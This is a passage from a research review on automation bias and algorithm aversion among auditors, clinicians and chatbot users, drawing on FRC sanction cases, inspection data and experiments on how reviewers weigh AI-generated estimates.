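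A higher discount rate lowers value in use, so accepting 15.2% did not by itself favour the company. But the team thought the cash flows were optimistic and relied on the high rate to offset this, without quantifying the optimism in pounds. Under the plan, profits would return to pre-pandemic levels within three years, although retail revenue had been falling since 2018 and actual results had fallen short of past forecasts by 12% on average. When the team cut yearly growth in product revenue by three percentage points, the headroom became a £7 million shortfall. This understated the shortfall, because the team's spreadsheet used a tax rate of 19% in years when it should have been 25%.

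One mistake shows how checking assumptions separately can fail. For the years after the forecast, the model assumed capital spending of £20 million a year but a tax deduction for depreciation of £40 million a year. A reviewer might accept either number alone, but they can't both hold indefinitely, because a company that keeps writing off twice what it spends will eventually have assets worth less than zero.

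Management had overstated the unit's carrying amount by a net £26 million, which made the headroom look smaller than it was, but correcting all the errors would have materially reduced the headroom. The FRC did not question the accounts or allege that N Brown needed to book an impairment. After discounts, KPMG's fine was about £711,000 and Sykes's about £51,000. The FRC does not mention AI in this case either, and Sykes signed the audit report in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

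Auditors of other companies have since admitted similar failings on accounts from the same period. EY did too little to challenge the forecasts of the furniture retailer Made.com, according to the FRC's *Sanctions against Ernst & Young LLP and Ms Julie Carlyle* (2026). Forvis Mazars's work on expected credit losses at the catalogue retailer Studio Retail had "numerous, serious and pervasive failings", according to the FRC's *Sanctions against Forvis Mazars LLP and Mr David Allen* (2026). These cases show how audits of estimates fail, but not how often, because the FRC investigates only a few audits.

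### What inspectors find now

The broadest figures come from the International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR), which surveys regulators' inspections of firms in six global audit networks. Its *Survey of Inspection Findings 2025* (2026) reports that inspectors looked at the work on estimates in 498 audits, mostly of listed companies, and found at least one significant deficiency in 112 of them (22%). That rate was up from 16% a year earlier and was the highest for any area of the audit.

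Of the 166 individual findings on estimates, 95 were failures to assess whether assumptions were reasonable, including failures to consider contrary evidence, and only 31 were about testing the accuracy of data. This fits what Griffith and colleagues heard from auditors, who verify inputs more readily than they judge whether a forecast is believable.

An inspection finding means the auditor fell significantly short of the standards, but the accounts may still be right. Inspectors in many countries also deliberately choose riskier audits, so the 22% is not the failure rate for all audits, and a rise in one year may reflect which audits they chose. Most of the problem can't be due to generative AI, because the rate was already 19% in the 2021 survey, before ChatGPT existed. The latest survey mostly covers accounts from 2023 and 2024, when some finance teams may already have been using language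 models.

American inspection results for the largest firms have improved sharply. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions in 8% of the audits the PCAOB inspected in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The rates for BDO and Grant Thornton were still 34% and 33%. These figures cover all areas of the audit, so the rate for estimates could have moved differently. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* lists insurance reserves, which are estimates, among the problems at EY.

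*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, questions whether audits improved that much. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been 17% rather than 8%, and the PCAOB has not identified any change in how the firms work that would explain the difference. A change in how inspectors work could also lower the rate, so the 8% is weak evidence that the largest firms have solved the problem.

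In the UK, the FRC's 2026 inspections found fewer seriously deficient audits, but the Centre for Public Interest Audit says problems persist, particularly with impairment.

### What an AI-written figure and memo add

AI does not change management's incentives or the uncertainty of the forecasts. If an AI system had built N Brown's model from the same three-year plan, the auditors would still have needed evidence that falling retail sales were about to recover.

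The main change with AI is that explaining and revising an estimate takes little work. N Brown took 11 weeks to get from its first model to its last. A finance team using AI could rebuild a model around a new method in an afternoon and attach a well-argued paper defending it. The auditors would have to assess every version before the same reporting deadline. An AI-written memo can also give a source for every assumption, which suits an auditor who checks assumptions one at a time. The audit file would look more complete, even if the evidence for the forecast as a whole was no better.

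AI could also hide clues from auditors. The sender of the N Brown email told Sykes plainly that the company disliked the old method's result. If the sender had typed that complaint into an AI system and asked for a technical paper, the auditors might have seen only the paper. A vague or clumsy explanation can also show an auditor where the finance team is unsure, but a language model will make it read smoothly.

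But AI might well have caught several of the errors that KPMG's team missed, such as the wrong tax rate or the mismatch between spending and depreciation. In the valuation benchmark by Lu and colleagues, AI agents were much better at this kind of mechanical work than at judgment. Auditors who used AI to find such errors would have more time to question the forecasts, if their firms let them spend it that way.

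Auditors already accept weak estimates from people, so an experiment in which they accept a wrong figure from an AI system doesn't show that AI made them less careful. Researchers also need to give comparable auditors the same wrong figure from a person and see whether they challenge it more often.

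## Automation bias and what causes it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output while neglecting to check it or to consider contrary information. Researchers first described it in aircraft cockpits, then found it in hospitals, and have recently begun testing people who use chatbots. Most of their volunteers were students, pilots, doctors and people recruited online. The results help explain why a reviewer might accept a wrong impairment figure, but they can't be used to estimate how often auditors do so.

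### Errors of commission and omission

The usual definition comes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes their description of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". That is, people accept the output instead of looking for information themselves, which can lead to two kinds of error.

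In a commission error, someone follows wrong output without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Suppose the AI-drafted memo for the £150 million unit uses long-term growth of 2.5%, while a trade body's report in the audit file forecasts 2%. A reviewer who has the report and still approves 2.5% makes a commission error. At 2%, the company would have to book a £2.3 million impairment loss.

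In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Suppose the audit firm's own AI tool searches the company's documents for signs of impairment and misses the customer who has given notice. The reviewer investigates and clears every item on the tool's list but never opens the board minutes. This error is harder to notice afterwards because the file shows careful work on every item listed.

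Complacency is closely related to automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes them as using "complacency" for the tendency to rely on automated advice and "bias" for the tendency to adopt it without independent verification. A manager who stops spot-checking a tool after a year without problems has become complacent, even if the tool makes no mistakes. The manager shows automation bias in a particular decision, by adopting a figure that a check would have called into question.

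Accepting AI output without checking it can also be sensible. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) sets out the field's usual distinction between misuse (over-reliance) and disuse (neglect of a helpful system, often after too many false alarms). People avoid both when their trust matches the system's reliability. An auditor has good reason to trust a tool that has matched thousands of invoices correctly, but that record doesn't justify trusting its terminal values.

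### The flight simulator experiments

The best-known early experiments are by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students flew simulated flights on a computer. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and pressed a button whenever an event needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

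The aid failed to announce six out of 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students using it knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
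| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved overall performance but caused errors that hardly anyone made without it. Whether it is worth using depends on how serious those errors are. On an audit, one missed impairment could matter more than many correctly matched invoices.

The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, even though they thought its instructions were correct only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Blind faith in the aid therefore doesn't explain these errors.

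In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member, telling students that they must verify every instruction, or showing the word "Verify" beside each one made no measurable difference to either kind of error. Students who were taught about the two errors and how to prevent them followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but this teaching didn't reduce the number of events they missed.

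Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which an automated message falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Almost all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, though they later said on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough reason to do so.

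Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. If reviewers do the same, they could in good faith document supporting evidence that nobody saw. When the experimenters made pilots accountable, it had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

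A reviewer has days to assess an impairment estimate. The students in the simulated flight had ten seconds to react before a gauge returned to normal, and they also had to hold a joystick steady. But they could find the right answer by glancing at a gauge they knew to be accurate, whereas nothing in an audit file gives the true growth rate.

Medical research produced similar findings under more realistic conditions. A 2012 review of studies of clinical decision-support systems by Goddard and colleagues found that incorrect advice led clinicians into commission errors, according to *Trusting the Tool*. The size of the problem depended partly on how the system presented its advice and how much effort users put into checking it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which a computer had wrongly read patients' heart traces as showing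 atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of these cases, a much better result than the students achieved, but about a tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### Why people accept the output

An audit manager who opens an AI-drafted impairment memo late one evening during the busiest month of the year is likely to accept its growth rate, for several reasons.

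The system probably has a good record. It may have extracted contract dates and matched invoices for months, nearly always correctly. The manager's trust from those tasks can easily carry over to the growth rate, which depends far more on judgment.

In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment shows that experienced professionals can follow wrong advice within their own specialty, but it can't show how much of the effect came from the ten correct suggestions,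 since all the radiologists saw those first.

The manager may also trust the system's judgment over their own. Skitka and her colleagues suggested that people treat computers as authorities, partly because they believe computers are smarter than they themselves are. That belief is plausible when the system can read every document in the file and the manager has no time to. Aviation Today points out that people could also defer because they doubt themselves. For example, a pilot who has lost track of events may assume that the computer is still tracking them.

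The memo is also well written. Fluent, confident text may worsen automation bias, as many writers on AI believe, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly for clinicians using generative AI. The bias can also occur without fluent text. The flight simulator's aid gave only short instructions, and the students followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

Then the manager has to decide whether to check the growth rate. Accepting it takes no time. Checking it means finding the trade body's report, seeing how it defines the industry, comparing the forecast with the unit's own history and perhaps asking a valuation specialist. The rate will often turn out to be reasonable, so the work can feel wasted. The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence led by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment suggesting that even a little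 extra effort matters. The 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of suggestions they believed came from AI, and they corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when correcting them took more effort. People with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

The manager also has other files to finish. Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. On this account, a busy person takes attention away from whatever seems least likely to go wrong, such as a usually reliable system. The person may still look at the output but not think about it hard enough to notice a conflict.

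Time pressure is different from workload, and the evidence that it causes automation bias is weaker. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology experts switched from a correct judgment to a wrong AI suggestion about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure, although their mistakes were larger when they had to hurry. These results give little support to the common belief that rushed people accept more wrong advice. They don't rule out an effect of workload on auditors, because the experts faced a short deadline rather than a month of overlapping audits.

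Finally, the manager may feel that the system shares the responsibility. In Skitka's first experiment, students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them hand off responsibility tended to miss more events (correlation 0.44) and follow more wrong instructions (0.66). They were asked about this after the flights, so some may have been explaining their behaviour in hindsight rather than reporting its cause.

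### How to measure over-reliance

The simplest measure of automation bias is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. If a reviewer sees 20 AI-generated impairment figures with planted errors and accepts 12, the rate is 60%. On its own, this rate is weak evidence of a bias toward AI, because the same reviewer might have accepted 11 of the 20 from a colleague. The test also needs some correct figures, to identify reviewers who score 0% only because they reject everything.

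Published rates can look far apart just because researchers divide by different totals. The 7% for pathology experts is 38 harmful switches out of 560 assessments, including the many where the AI was right or the expert already agreed with it. Skitka's 65% is out of wrong instructions only, so the two figures don't show that pathologists are nine times more careful than students.

Estimates are amounts, so a reviewer can also accept part of the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

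Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means that they split the difference, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. Suppose a reviewer believes that the £150 million unit needs a 10% discount rate and 2% growth, which gives a value in use of £129 million. The AI-generated estimate is £156 million. After reading the memo, the reviewer settles on £150 million:

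(150 − 129) / (156 − 129) = 21 / 27 ≈ 0.78

The reviewer rejected the AI's estimate of £156 million, and the file would show a disagreement of £6 million. But the reviewer's new estimate equals the carrying amount of £150 million, so the £21 million impairment they started with has gone. Earlier research cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that people usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. A reviewer who moved that far towards the AI's figure would estimate £138 million and still report a £12 million loss.

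A high weight can be justified. If the AI's estimates are usually much more accurate than the reviewer's, 0.78 could even be too low. To detect algorithm aversion, which means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine, researchers have to give a comparable group the same advice from a human.

The formula also requires an estimate that the person made before seeing the advice. Audit reviewers seldom make one, because they normally see management's figure first.

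### Experiments with chatbots

The largest effects in recent research come from volunteers answering short questions with a chatbot. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three main experiments and a small online replication, with 1,372 people in all. The questions were puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

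Participants with AI access could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

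The 79.8% figure overstates the assistant's influence, because its wrong answers were ones that people tend to reach by themselves. Accuracy is a better measure. People without AI answered 45.8% of questions correctly, while those with access scored 71.0% on questions where the assistant was set to be right and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong. The wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, which is a substantial drop.

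Access to AI also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Reviewers often use their own confidence to decide whether to look further, so the added confidence could matter as much as the errors.

Shaw and Nave then limited people to 30 seconds per question, which barely affected how often they followed wrong answers (72.3%, compared with 74.6% without a limit). This agrees with the result for pathologists. Paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right had a bigger effect. It raised the share of wrong answers they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, though they still followed most of them. Auditors have strong reasons to be right, but they rarely learn soon afterwards whether an estimate such as a terminal value was correct.

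Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. According to a summary by Wharton Executive Education (2026), they argue that AI has become a third system of thought, as influential as intuition and deliberation. The experiments recorded people's answers but not whether they thought about them first, so some participants may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. This matters for impairment reviews because a rule that makes reviewers read more slowly would help only those who weren't reading carefully.

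Marcoccia and colleagues studied a different response, declining to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about tiny details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film. They chose an AI model that nearly always got these questions wrong, and participants could say they didn't know. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%.

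In the versions without money at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. AI therefore led some people away from answers they would have got right. Average confidence, measured in one of the experiments, rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100.

Small payments for right answers and equal penalties for wrong ones helped a little. With these incentives in the third study, people with AI declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, while people without AI declined 41% of the time. Showing the advice automatically had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

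An auditor's equivalent of "I don't know" is to conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support any figure and ask for more. Auditors may be less likely to do this when a memo gives a definite growth rate. But film trivia is a poor stand-in for a valuation, and these volunteers risked ten cents per question, while an auditor risks a regulatory fine. The AI was also wrong almost every time, so the experiments don't show what happens when it is usually right, as a good audit tool would be.

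Professionals who use language models can also show automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. Bengio and colleagues conclude that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has grown since the start of 2025. They add that the bias's size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are, and that few studies follow users over long periods.

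### When people rely on AI too little

Other experiments found the opposite problem, under-reliance on AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared US military cadets at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants answered on their own before seeing any advice. Automation bias, defined as switching to a wrong AI answer, occurred in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. In both groups, people rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice.

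The most careful evidence of under-reliance comes from doctors. In late 2025, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, surveyed 372 Danish primary care physicians from about a fifth of the country's clinics. Each physician read six descriptions of hypothetical patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection and estimated the probability of an infection, then estimated it again after seeing a positive or negative result. Half the physicians, chosen at random, saw results from a urine dipstick, a test they use all the time. The others saw results from a hypothetical AI tool that used the patient's medical history.

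Huang and colleagues told both groups that their test would detect 80% of infections and correctly clear 60% of patients without one. Because the accuracy was identical, the physicians should have changed their estimates by the same amount whichever test they saw. But they changed them by an average of 18.5 percentage points with the dipstick and about 11 with the AI, which is 41% less.

Most of the gap seems to come from physicians who ignored the AI, rather than from all physicians discounting it slightly. In the AI group, 34.1% of physicians changed their estimates by less than three points in most cases, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group. Those who ignored the AI tended to be sceptical of it and concerned that they couldn't see how it worked. They practised and prescribed similarly to the other physicians, but their clinics used less technology.

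The physicians who did use the AI also gave too little weight to its negative results. If 50 of 100 patients were infected, the test would be positive for 40 infected and 20 healthy patients, so a positive result would raise the probability of infection from 50% to 67%. It would be negative for 10 infected and 30 healthy patients, so a negative result would lower the probability to 25%. The negative result is more informative, and the physicians treated it that way when it came from a dipstick. When it came from the AI, they gave it about the same weight as a positive result. They therefore prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after an equally reliable negative dipstick result.

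This is strong evidence that experts can undervalue a new AI tool, but algorithm aversion may not be the main reason. The physicians already knew the dipstick, so they may have been wary of the AI tool more because it was new than because it was a machine. The tool also gave only a yes or no, without the fluent explanation a language model would provide. An auditor who has used the same AI system for two years might respond quite differently.

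In a later part of the same survey, physicians counted the same evidence twice. Huang and colleagues showed them an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed, and told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. The two results should then have counted for little more than one, but these physicians changed their estimates almost as much as those who believed the results were independent. An auditor would make the same mistake by running management's cash-flow forecast through the audit firm's AI and then treating a similar value in use as separate support for management's figure.

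Dratsch's radiologists and the pilots are exceptions to the apparent pattern of amateurs trusting AI too much and experts trusting it too little. Whether people form a view before seeing the AI's answer may matter more than their expertise. The Danish physicians, the pathologists and the participants in the West Point comparison all committed to an answer first, and they changed their minds fairly seldom or by modest amounts. Shaw and Nave's volunteers and Marcoccia's could consult the chatbot before forming any view. These experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, so the order may not be the cause. But a reviewer who opens an AI-drafted impairment memo before thinking about the growth rate is in the same position as those volunteers.

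## What experiments show when accountants and auditors are given AI estimates

The best-known experiment on auditors and AI found that they trusted it too little. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that a client's estimate was too optimistic. Auditors who believed the evidence came from their own firm's AI proposed smaller corrections than those who believed it came from a human specialist. Later experiments found conditions in which this difference disappears, and a smaller and weaker group of studies suggests that auditors sometimes trust technology too much.

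### When the audit firm's AI contradicts management

Commerford and colleagues were looking for algorithm aversion, which psychologists had already found in other settings. In a 2009 experiment by Önkal and colleagues, the same advice about share prices had more influence on people who believed a person had given it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people predicting students' performance preferred their own judgment even after feedback showed that an algorithm was more accurate. One explanation is that people expect a machine to be perfect, so when it makes a mistake they lose trust in it faster than they would in a person.

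*Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the 2022 paper, gives the details. The participants were 170 audit seniors at Big Four firms, with about four years' experience on average. Each played the auditor in charge at a fictional bank and assessed its allowance for loan losses, which depended partly on the value of the property securing the loans. Property prices had risen quickly since the last appraisals, so the bank and its auditor agreed that the old values were too low. The audit firm updated them using three price indices, while the bank used only the two most aggressive, which made its expected losses smaller. By the audit firm's figures, the bank had overstated its profit by $28 million.

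The researchers told some seniors that the firm's valuation specialists had produced these figures, and told others that its AI system had. They described the accuracy and reliability of both sources in identical words. They also varied how the bank had updated the property values. In one version, the bank applied detailed market data to every loan in the same way, so its inputs looked objective. In the other, loan officers and credit analysts used their own judgment. The bank's values were the same in both versions, and management could bias them in either, since even the market-data method requires someone to choose the data.

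Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, used a similar design with 98 audit managers, who averaged about seven years' experience. Their fictional client was an insurer that had set aside $560 million for claims. Management expected people to travel 16% less than before the pandemic, which would mean fewer car accidents. The audit firm's specialist, again either human or AI, expected a drop of only 10% and estimated the reserve at $588 million, which was $28 million above management's figure, the same gap as in the earlier study. Some auditors received a brief memo from the specialist, and others received the same memo with an extra section on the factors behind the travel forecast.

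| Average adjustment proposed, when the evidence pointed to $28 million | Evidence from the firm's AI | Evidence from a human specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, objective-looking inputs | $11.2m | $19.8m |
| Bank, inputs from staff judgment | $19.9m | $22.1m |
| Insurer, brief explanation | $12.8m | $19.2m |
| Insurer, detailed explanation | $16.7m | $15.7m |

When the bank's inputs looked objective, seniors given the AI evidence proposed adjustments 43% smaller than seniors given the same evidence from a human. When the inputs came from staff judgment, the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Both groups were about equally sure that their firm considered the source credible. Objective-looking inputs improved both groups' opinion of the bank's evidence, but this better opinion clearly reduced the adjustments only in the AI group. Seniors seem to have been more willing to discount contrary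 evidence from AI when management's evidence looked credible.

This matters for impairment because management can make a subjective assumption look objective. The 2.5% growth rate for the £150 million unit could come from a published industry forecast, but management would still have chosen the forecast. An AI-written memo that cites a source for every assumption might make them look objective too, although neither experiment tested that.

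The finding about objective-looking inputs is fragile. The researchers excluded 29 people who couldn't correctly recall who had supplied the audit firm's evidence or how the bank had made its estimate. With everyone included, the bank's process no longer made a statistically significant difference to how auditors treated the AI. Researchers often exclude inattentive participants, but a result that depends on doing so needs to be replicated. The insurance experiment strengthens the broader finding of aversion because it used more senior auditors and a different estimate.

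In the insurance case, the extra detail removed the gap between the AI and the human specialist, but not simply by raising trust in the AI. The average adjustment rose by about $4 million with the AI and fell by about $3.5 million with the human, though neither change was statistically significant on its own. Across both sources, managers proposed an average adjustment of about $16 million with either memo. Commerford and Holman argue that managers with little detail relied on who the specialist was, while those with more detail judged the evidence, including the weaknesses in the human's work. This is a good reason to explain an AI system's figure, but the experiment doesn't show that better explanations make auditors challenge management harder overall.

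No group in either experiment proposed the full $28 million on average, though that wasn't necessarily the right answer, because the audit firm's figure was also an estimate. When the bank's inputs looked objective, seniors with human evidence left about $8 million of the difference uncorrected, and those with AI evidence left almost $9 million more. About half of the AI group's shortfall would therefore have existed without AI.

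### What changes the weight auditors give to AI

One experiment dealt directly with impairment. In *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, Ulla and Commerford (2023) tested 100 auditors with an average of 7.5 years' experience. A fictional oil and gas company had written down a drilling patent by $13.2 million. The audit firm's valuation system estimated a loss $10.5 million larger, mainly because it forecast slower growth in the patent's revenue.

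The researchers told some auditors that the system used learning algorithms, which adapt to new data, and told others that its algorithms were fixed. The auditors also saw four forecasts of natural gas prices, which affected the value of the patent. These forecasts followed a steady path for some auditors, but fluctuated and diverged for others. The average forecast for each year was the same, so only the uncertainty differed.

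When the forecasts diverged, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.6 million with the learning system and $5.0 million with the fixed one. When the forecasts were steady, the averages were $5.7 million and $6.7 million respectively, a difference that could be chance. The evidence is thin, because even the difference with diverging forecasts narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the standard two-sided test. The experiment also had no human specialist for comparison, so it can't show whether these auditors were averse to algorithms.

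Both systems gave the same figure, and the auditors had no track record showing that the learning system was more accurate, so they were responding to how it was described. Gies Business' *Study* (2025), an article on the version since published in *The Accounting Review*, quotes Ulla's advice that how a firm describes its systems can significantly influence how much people rely on them. Firms could encourage reliance on a good system by describing it favorably, but this would presumably also work for a bad one.

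Ulla and Commerford repeated the test with 145 online volunteers who had business degrees and played company managers. They valued the patent themselves and then saw an estimate from the system that was always 20% lower. Under high uncertainty, the average weight of advice was 0.75 for the learning system and 0.63 for the fixed one. Under low uncertainty, it was 0.62 and 0.64 respectively. On average, the volunteers moved well over halfway towards the system's figure after committing to their own. Estimating first evidently doesn't always stop people from adopting a machine's number, at least when they have little experience of the task.

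Auditors' sense of control may matter too. *Control issues* (Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2024) linked auditors' reliance on AI for a fair value estimate to whether they could provide input and how much control they felt they had. In *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership* (Holmstrom, 2021), senior auditors from two Big Four firms independently estimated a company's warranty costs and compared the result with management's lower figure. Some used an analytics tool that showed only the inputs and the answer, while others used a spreadsheet that also showed the calculation. Some chose an important input themselves, while others read that their team had chosen it.

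Across all of Holmstrom's participants, neither the tool nor the choice of input had a clear effect. But auditors with some experience of warranty estimates gave the independent estimate less weight when they could not see the calculation, unless they had chosen the input. Because this result appeared only in a subgroup, it is no more than suggestive.

An experiment on data analytics by Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby, described in NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*, found a much larger effect. They gave 173 audit practitioners a sales analysis that contained a warning sign of possible fraud. Among those told they had developed the test themselves, 54% wanted more work and took the matter to their boss or the client's management. Only 26% did so when told they had inherited the test, or 34% when it came with a memo about its development. The tools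 were not AI, but auditors also inherit a tool when they use a valuation model built by a central technology team.

Some auditors may give AI less weight because it makes them feel inadequate. *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with highly experienced auditors. The auditors mostly ranked analytical thinking among their strongest skills, and data analytics and IT among their weakest. They then wrote about either their strongest or their weakest skills before assessing an aggressive discount rate that management had proposed. A valuation specialist always criticised the rate, and the researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

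Auditors who had just written about their weakest skills gave the specialist's advice significantly less weight when it relied heavily on AI, and they considered the specialist less competent. Auditors who had written about their strongest skills did not discount AI-reliant advice, and in the second experiment they gave it more weight than a neutral group did. Moone (2026), in *Study*, reports that the neutral group wrote about their commute, and that the researchers recruited participants through Dutch audit firms and ran the sessions on paper to prevent distractions. Moone quotes one researcher calling the effects "really strong", but neither account gives figures. If the finding holds up, an audit firm that keeps telling its most experienced people to catch up on AI could make them less willing to use it, and so more likely to accept an aggressive estimate.

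In all these experiments, the audit firm's evidence gave auditors good reason to doubt management, so the researchers could treat relying on that evidence more as an improvement. None of the experiments also tested whether auditors would reject bad AI advice. An auditor who feels confident after writing about their strengths might accept a wrong figure more readily too. It is therefore unclear whether these measures improve auditors' judgment or just make them more willing to accept AI advice.

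### Evidence that auditors trust technology too much

The most direct evidence of over-reliance comes from a working paper, *Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism* (Peters, 2022), although it concerns automated tools in general, not AI-generated estimates. Auditors were less sceptical of work by automated tools than of the same work by a member of the audit team, so a general reluctance to check can't explain the result. Encouraging auditors to think of counterarguments reduced the effect. Peters found no evidence that the lower scepticism carried over to later tasks.

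Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes another experiment, in which 84 auditors made a preliminary assessment of a business unit's fair value for a goodwill impairment test. Management had concluded that there was no impairment, but the researchers had planted errors and inconsistent assumptions that made the fair value too high. They told some auditors that the engagement partner considered previous audits too sceptical, and others that the partner considered them not sceptical enough. They also described the auditors' analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

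When the partner wanted less scepticism, auditors gave too much weight to evidence that supported the partner's preference if they thought their tool was sophisticated, but not if they thought the same tool was less sophisticated. When the partner wanted more scepticism, the description of the tool made no difference. The researchers call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to something else. The description seems to have made the auditors more comfortable giving the partner the answer they thought the partner wanted; they weren't simply accepting what the tool told them. All 84 auditors came through one researcher's professional network, so the result needs repeating with a broader group.

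*A Blockchain Halo?* reports an experiment involving blockchain, a shared digital record of transactions designed to be hard to alter. According to the abstract, auditors with greater awareness of blockchain judged management's biased projections more favourably, and were more willing to reach a conclusion, when the client planned to adopt it in an unrelated part of the business. This trust was misplaced because blockchain could not make those projections more reliable.

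Campbell, Ramamoorti and Calderon surveyed members of the American Institute of CPAs, the US accountants' professional body, about audit evidence from blockchain systems in *Automation Bias and the “Goldilocks Effect” in Auditing Blockchain*. They distinguish the right amount of scepticism (the Goldilocks effect) from too much trust (the halo effect) and too little (the hype effect). Most responses leaned towards too much trust. A survey is weaker evidence of what auditors would do on a real engagement than an experiment is. Blockchain evidence also concerns recorded transactions, which are much easier to verify than a growth rate for the next decade.

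No published experiment appears to have measured how auditors respond to an estimate from generative AI. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors’ Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters proposed two experiments in which auditors would either complete a loan-loss task themselves or prompt generative AI to do it. They predict that using AI for the task would make auditors less motivated and worsen their judgment on the next one. The AI should be able to complete the loan-loss task without help, so the experiments would measure how using it affects auditors afterward, not whether they catch its mistakes.

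### How company managers respond

Managers decide whether to accept an auditor's proposed correction, so their view of AI matters too. The Wisconsin School of Business's *Are Financial Managers Ready to Act on AI Audit Data?* (2026) describes an experiment by Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie with 115 financial executives, 62% of whom were chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers. Each decided how much to write down a fictional company's patent after the auditor proposed a lower value. The researchers varied whether the company had used AI or human specialists to value the patent, and whether the auditor had used AI.

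When the company used AI, executives moved nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure if the auditor also used AI, a difference of about $1.05 million. When the company relied on people, the auditor's use of AI mattered little. Estep told Goizueta Business School that managers take their company's use of AI as a sign that using it is acceptable, which makes the auditor's figure seem more accurate. The result is encouraging because the executives accepted a larger write-down, which managers usually have an incentive to avoid. But the case was hypothetical, and none of their bonuses depended on the answer.

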